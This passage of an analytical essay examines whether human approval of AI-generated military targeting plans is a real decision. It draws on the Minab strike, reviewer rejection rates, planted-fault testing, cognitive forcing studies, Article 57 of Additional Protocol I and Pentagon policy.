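Reviewers who looked for different things might have broken the pattern. Central Command's civilian-harm team, which would have mapped civilian life around a target, had shrunk from ten people to one, according to the officials, and nobody on it reviewed the Minab site. This was partly because of the staff cuts and partly because leaders had decided not to involve the team in planning. The Los Angeles Times reports that it is unclear whether a civilian-harm review would have raised questions about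 the site. American doctrine also allows for an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested this check before the strikes.

Klein and Kahneman's conditions for good intuition imply that reviewers also need to learn about their mistakes. Cohen's sources say that while other commanders were still attacking Iran, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from the people involved in the Minab strike. By early July, the military had also not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment. A U.S. official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. Even so, reviewers who approved targets in March and April may have learned little from the error in February.

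### Whether the saved time goes to hard cases

Defenders of targeting software argue that it gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, told an interviewer in March 2026 that before such tools, analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the gathering, the same staff could spend more than 30 times as long on analysis.

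However, the staff may shrink. If Cukor's figure applied to the 2,000 people in the Iraq cell, they did as much analysis as 60 people would full time. The 18th Airborne's 20 people could do only a third as much, even if they never gathered any data. The comparison is rough because Cukor was speaking loosely, many of the 2,000 were not analysts, and the software does some of the analysis. Still, if the staff shrinks enough, each target can get less human attention despite a large saving in time.

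Commanders can also use the saved time on more targets. CSIS says the 1,000 strikes on Iran on the first day were ten times what was possible before Maven. It claims that the system speeds up targeting without any loss of rigour, but supports this with productivity figures, not error rates. An Israeli colonel told Bloomberg in 2023 that AI had cut hours of work to minutes, with a few more minutes for human review, and that the same number of people could now do much more.

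Some evidence points the other way. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, and worked with developers to improve it. After Minab, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. Software could run such a check on every target in a list of 1,000, which would help tired reviewers find the few that need an hour of review. But there is no record of whether commanders then allow that hour. In the Minab case, according to CNN, commanders had warnings and went ahead anyway.

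### The missing rejection rates

Neither military has published how many of its software's proposals people reject, at what stage or why. The 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran could have come from 1,050 recommendations or from 5,000. Review times are also mostly unknown, apart from anecdotes such as the Lavender officer's 20 seconds.

Error rates at earlier stages are a poor substitute. According to Military Times, Pentagon data show that Maven correctly identifies objects about 60 per cent of the time, so analysts who are doing their jobs must be correcting a large share of its labels. But rejecting a label on a truck is much easier than refusing a target that several colleagues have already approved. And the school at Minab was on the list because of a database entry, not an image label.

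Kochavi said that Israeli forces attacked about half of the 100 targets Gospel produced each day, which is a rare clue to how often reviewers rejected its targets. He did not say why they left the rest. Reviewers may have rejected all 50, which would mean they were checking the software's work strictly, or they may have rejected only 5 and approved another 45 that were not attacked because no aircraft was free.

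## Designs and rules that make approval a real decision

Even if armies published their rejection rates, outsiders would learn only how often reviewers reject proposals, not whether they reject the right ones. Suppose a program proposes 100 plans, 5 of which are defective. A reviewer who rejects 5 plans at random would have the same rejection rate as one who rejects exactly the 5 defective plans.

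| | Random reviewer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Plans approved | 95 | 95 |
| Defective plans caught, on average | 0.25 | 5 |
| Sound plans rejected, on average | 4.75 | 0 |
| Defective share of the approved plans | 5% | 0% |

Both reviewers approve 95 per cent of the plans. But the random reviewer has a 77 per cent chance of catching nothing, and the plans she approves are as likely to be defective as if nobody had looked at them. To tell the two apart, an evaluator could calculate:

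discrimination = share of defective plans rejected − share of sound plans rejected

The careful reviewer scores 1. The random reviewer scores 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, as does anyone who approves everything or refuses everything. But the evaluator has to know which plans were defective, and in a war that may never become clear.

Ben Green makes a similar point about civilian agencies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Frequent overrides do not prove that oversight works, because people may be overruling the algorithm when it is right. Green also thinks such policies can do harm, because promising human oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and lets agencies and vendors avoid blame for it.

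### What a real approval requires

For an approval to be real, the commander needs alternatives, relevant information, time and the freedom to refuse. Her answer must also depend on the quality of the plan, so that she would not have approved a bad one.

That last requirement has a basis in philosophy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that a person can be "in the loop" without being in control, for example if her only task is to press a button when a light comes on. They build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action only if the process behind it responds to reasons. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may know that he should go out to help someone, but his fear keeps him indoors whatever the reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this condition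 to people and machines acting together, and call it tracking. If there were children at a target, the system would have to detect them and the attack would have to change in response.

No commander could catch every fault, since there are some that nobody can detect at the time. Fischer and Ravizza require only that a person respond to strong reasons in a broad enough range of circumstances. By that standard, a commander who would reject a route through a crowded village makes a real decision even if she misses a radio fault that nobody could have foreseen.

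Tracking, the requirement that a system respond to the relevant human reasons, does not by itself make a commander's approval a real decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow those reasons to come from designers or legislators instead of the operator. A program that faithfully applied a minister's rules could therefore be under meaningful human control even if the commander who signed its plans contributed nothing.

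Commanders need an alternative because armies require approval partly to stop bad plans, and a commander with nothing else to order can't stop one. This is true even if Fischer and Ravizza are right that people can be responsible for an action when they could not have brought about any other outcome. The alternative can come from outside the program's list. Klein's fire officers usually considered one plan at a time, but they could drop it for another. For the coastal radar, a standing order to jam it from a distance might be enough.

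The commander needs whatever information might change her decision, which can be quite short. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a hypothetical example in their policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*. A target is about to move, so an analyst asks for strike options that use only forces already nearby. The program finds one and shows that the available munition has a larger blast radius, along with a new estimate of civilian harm. The commander and her lawyer can then weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians.

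Time helps a reviewer only if she can spend it on the plans that need it. With 50 minutes for 100 plans, she has an average of 30 seconds per plan. If she gives four minutes to each of the ten hardest, she has less than seven seconds for each of the other 90. That may well be sensible, but whoever picks the ten also decides which plans get a real review. If software picks them, an evaluator has to test that choice too.

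A "reject" button is not enough to make an officer free to refuse a machine's plan. Kahn and colleagues recall that the British Post Office's faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches, many of whom had complained that the figures were wrong. An officer who sees people punished for doubting a program will learn not to doubt it. Refusals still need to have some consequences, because a commander who carelessly rejects sound plans may also get people killed. It would be fairer to judge a refusal by what the commander knew at the time, and to examine mistaken approvals as closely as mistaken refusals.

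### Testing reviewers with planted faults

An army can plant bad plans among the others to test whether its reviewers would stop them. Airports test screeners in a similar way with threat image projection, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags and afterwards shows the screener which were fake. The army's test should also include plans known to be sound, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every bad one. The army could also remove an obviously good plan from the list and record whether anyone asks for it.

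Such tests need many plans. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted faults, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. With one planted fault in every 50 plans, a test with 20 faults needs 1,000 plans, which would take most of a year for a commander who approved three a day.

Planting faults more often would give a quicker answer but change the behaviour being tested. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. The participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. An exercise in which a quarter of the plans are bad will therefore probably overstate how well officers would catch bad plans in a war if only one in 100 were bad. The finding also suggests that planting faults regularly might keep reviewers alert.

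Planted plans have other drawbacks. They must never reach the units, so the software needs a block that cancels them after approval, and the block could fail or cancel a real plan by mistake. Reviewers would spend scarce minutes on fakes, and might come to assume that any odd-looking plan was a test. These are good reasons to run most tests in exercises, although officers who know they are in an exercise may look harder than usual. The tests also contain only the faults that someone thought to include. Evaluators would surely include a target with an old photograph after the strike on the school at Minab, but fewer might have done so before it.

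Green wants governments to have this kind of evidence before they adopt an algorithm. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm, show that its proposed human oversight works, and submit both claims to public review. Military secrecy makes public review difficult, though legislators or inspectors could see the results in private. If officers caught only 10 per cent of planted faults, Green's argument implies that the army should restrict what the program may propose instead of requiring another signature. He doubts that training or better displays would close such a gap, though the evidence on displays is somewhat more encouraging.

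### Letting the commander plan first

One promising design reverses the usual order by having the commander sketch a plan and the software look for faults in it. Researchers call such a program a critiquing system. Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues tested one designed for blood banks, where laboratory staff have to work out which antibodies a patient's blood contains before a transfusion. As staff marked their conclusions on the screen, the program interrupted if a step looked mistaken. In the experiment, published in 1999, staff who received these critiques made fewer wrong identifications than staff who used the program without them.

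The main benefit for a commander is that she keeps her own first idea, even one the program could not have proposed, such as waiting.

The design takes time, and the program can flag problems only in what it can model. It may flag waiting as a mistake because its simulation gives waiting no benefit, and if too many warnings are unfounded, the commander will learn to ignore them all. Laboratory staff know their task well, while a commander with an unfamiliar mix of drones and ships may not be able to sketch much of a plan. She could still set an outline, such as jamming from the north with no crewed aircraft beyond the headland, and let the program choose the units.

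### Making people think before they accept advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgment, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 online participants. For each pictured meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave them advice, which was based on the right ingredient for 75 per cent of the meals. In the three forcing designs, people had to answer before they saw the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. In the simpler designs, they saw the advice and an explanation at once, sometimes with a warning that the AI was unsure.

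The results for choosing the ingredient to remove were:

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI did much better on those meals. Overall scores were almost the same whether people used the forcing designs or saw the advice at once, so those using the forcing designs must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The figures imply that they were right about 67 per cent of the time on those meals, compared with 72 per cent for people who saw the advice at once. If those rates held for other AIs, forcing would raise the overall score only when the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

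That estimate is rough, because the difference in overall scores was well within the margin of error. The estimate also counts every mistake equally. If a wrong attack is much worse than a needless delay, forcing would be worthwhile even with a much better program.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is little help in choosing which to copy. People who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an army that asked officers which display they preferred could easily pick the less protective one. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing was more helpful for people who enjoy mental effort. The participants were members of the public choosing food, so it is uncertain how far these findings apply to officers.

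*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-written plans for writing tasks, warns that too much disruption from forcing functions can add to people's mental load and make them perform worse. Even short pauses add up at the pace some armies want. At 1,000 proposals an hour, a 30-second wait for each would take more than eight hours of reviewers' time every hour.

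Reminders are easier to add, but people can ignore them. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts and extra checks to their driver-assistance software. Kahn and colleagues report that the update came without training or certification, and that drivers could easily ignore the instructions. American regulators began investigating the update four months after the recall. A message telling a commander to "review carefully" would probably have even less effect, since she could still approve the plan.

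### Changing the list itself

None of these steps adds a missing plan to the list. To offer real variety, a program could include only plans that are each the best available on at least one criterion the commander cares about. One plan might do the most damage to the radar, another might put the fewest crew at risk, and a third might cause the least expected harm to civilians. This rule would exclude decoys, because a plan that is worse than another on every criterion can't be the best on any. But it would also exclude a balanced plan that comes second on every criterion, so the list also needs a compromise plan.

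A commander can't read billions of discarded plans, but she could read a list with one line for each rule that removed some. For example, she might read that the dawn deadline removed 41,000 plans, and that the best of them would arrive eight minutes late and put no crew at risk. The program would have to keep scoring plans after they broke a rule, which takes computing time. The list would still omit any plan the program never generated. There seems to be no published test of such a list with commanders.

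Adjustable weights let a commander correct a formula that does not match her priorities, though the software must then search again. She can also cheat by moving the weights until the plan she already wants comes first, then citing its score as the reason for choosing it. The software should therefore record every change. It could also let her raise the weight on civilian harm on her own authority, but require a superior's agreement to lower it.

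### Talbert's safeguards and their price

Talbert focuses on the people who use the list. He proposes delaying the confidence percentage, which has some indirect support from one of Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs, in which people answered before they saw the advice. But because that design delayed the advice as well, its results may overstate what Talbert's proposal would achieve.

Talbert would also require the person authorising a strike to state in one sentence why this target meets the criteria at this moment. If she cannot put it plainly, the authorisation pauses. This takes little time, and having to address "at this moment" might lead her to ask how old the photograph is. He concedes that people under pressure may turn such rules into a ritual. Officers could paste in the same sentence every time or have a language model write it.

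An inspector could check for boilerplate reasons by taking ten approved plans, shuffling the reasons given for approving them, and asking an officer to match each reason to its plan. Guessing would produce one correct match on average. If the officer did little better than that over several sets, the reasons would be boilerplate.

Talbert's other main safeguard is that the person who finds a target should not also approve the attack. He notes that American practice for targets that appear during an operation already works much like this. For smaller units, he suggests a short break before approval or a check by someone else. He acknowledges that separation needs more people and causes delay. It also helps little if both people rely on the same database, so the approver should have a different source.

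He does not expect any of these safeguards to last in a command that rewards only speed. That seems right, so the freedom to refuse matters more than the layout of the screen.

### What the law requires of the approver

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains the most detailed treaty rules on approving an attack. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions to avoid or reduce civilian harm, and must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack.

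"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. An officer with 20 seconds before a missile hits is therefore required to check less than one with two days to prepare a target list. Armies that create their own time pressure by proposing more targets than their staff can examine have a weaker excuse for checking less.

If several targets would give a similar military advantage, Article 57 also requires the attacker to choose the one expected to endanger civilians least. A commander can't make that comparison if the software has already removed the safer target. The United States has not ratified the protocol and has denied that this rule binds it as customary law, although it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

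The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that people using decision-support systems must make the legal judgments themselves, and that relying solely on one program's output is unlikely to be enough to meet these duties. The ICRC is particularly worried about software that merges several steps into one recommendation. People used to take part in each step, but the commander may now decide only whether to trust the system.

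The ICRC recommends that users have enough time to deliberate and be able to understand a program's output, challenge it, check it against another source and disregard it when appropriate. It cites American Army guidance that slowing down, or "tactical patience", can reduce civilian casualties. These recommendations closely match the conditions for a real approval, but they set no minimum time per target, so an army could claim to meet them with either ten seconds or ten minutes. They also don't specify how many planted faults a reviewer should catch.

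American policy has a more specific gap, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. But the directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it finds possible targets and presents them to an operator. A missile system with that function would therefore be covered, while a planning program that serves many different weapons probably would not. The law of war still applies to the commander who uses the program.

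Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to name one person as accountable for each engagement, require legal reviews of the software, and preserve readable records of the software's reasoning. Naming one person would counter the temptation to approve a doubtful target because several others have also signed, but it could make that person a scapegoat. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people legally responsible for things they did not really control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

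The memo also proposes that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting. This proposal is open to Green's objection because it assumes that operators can review targets carefully. If 20 people had to review 1,000 targets an hour at three stages, they would have 24 seconds for each review. The Pentagon would have to limit the number of targets or hire far more reviewers, and the memo does not say which.

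### When seconds count

The best argument against these checks is that delay can kill people. Suppose a ship can fire twice at an incoming missile if it fires immediately, but only once if an officer first spends 15 seconds checking. If each shot has a 70 per cent chance of success, the ship stops 91 per cent of missiles without the check and 70 per cent with it. If a missile that gets through kills 20 sailors on average, the check leads to an average of 4.2 more deaths for every real missile.

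The check may also save lives. Suppose it prevents 80 per cent of mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, each of which would have killed a crew of two. It would save an average of 1.6 lives per false alarm, and be worthwhile only if more than 72 per cent of alarms were false. If the aircraft were an airliner with 290 people on board, like the one that USS Vincennes shot down, the check would save 232 lives per false alarm and be worthwhile if more than about 2 per cent of alarms were false. The same 15-second check could therefore lose more lives than it saves in the open ocean, yet be essential beneath a civilian air route.

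Talbert accepts that commanders must forgo some safeguards in missile defence or against a swarm of drones. He would keep them for deliberate strikes, where the consequences are irreversible and there is usually more time. This distinction is reasonable, though commanders may be tempted to treat every target as urgent if urgent cases are exempt from the rules.

A commander can give up the last-moment check and still make the decision. Before a ship enters dangerous waters, its captain could authorise the system to fire at anything that approaches above a certain speed and below a certain height, in one area, until six in the morning. She would have hours to study the rule, consult a lawyer, ask what else flies there and decide whether to refuse, so her approval could easily be more of a real decision than one given in ten seconds.

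Specialists disagree about whether such advance approval is enough. Mark Roorda thinks commanders can keep control of autonomous weapons through careful planning, while Peter Asaro insists that a person decide shortly before each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who report both views, give Roorda some support by arguing that responsibility for an outcome can trace back to an earlier choice, as a drunk driver's does to the decision to drink. They also discuss airline pilots, who normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency but have a duty to check beforehand that they can rely on it. Designers have a duty to make that check possible.

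Approving a rule in advance works only if the approver can foresee what she is approving. In 2003, the Patriot system's criteria for identifying missiles that home in on radar also matched a British Tornado jet. Evaluators can look for such mistakes by testing the rule on borderline cases, such as an airliner descending towards a nearby airport. The rule also needs an expiry time and someone who can cancel it if the facts change.

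By this standard, a captain can approve "fire at fast, low objects approaching from the east" in advance, because she knows roughly what will happen. She can't approve "carry out any plan that scores above 0.7" in advance, because she can't tell from the score whether the next plan will jam a radar or bomb a bridge.
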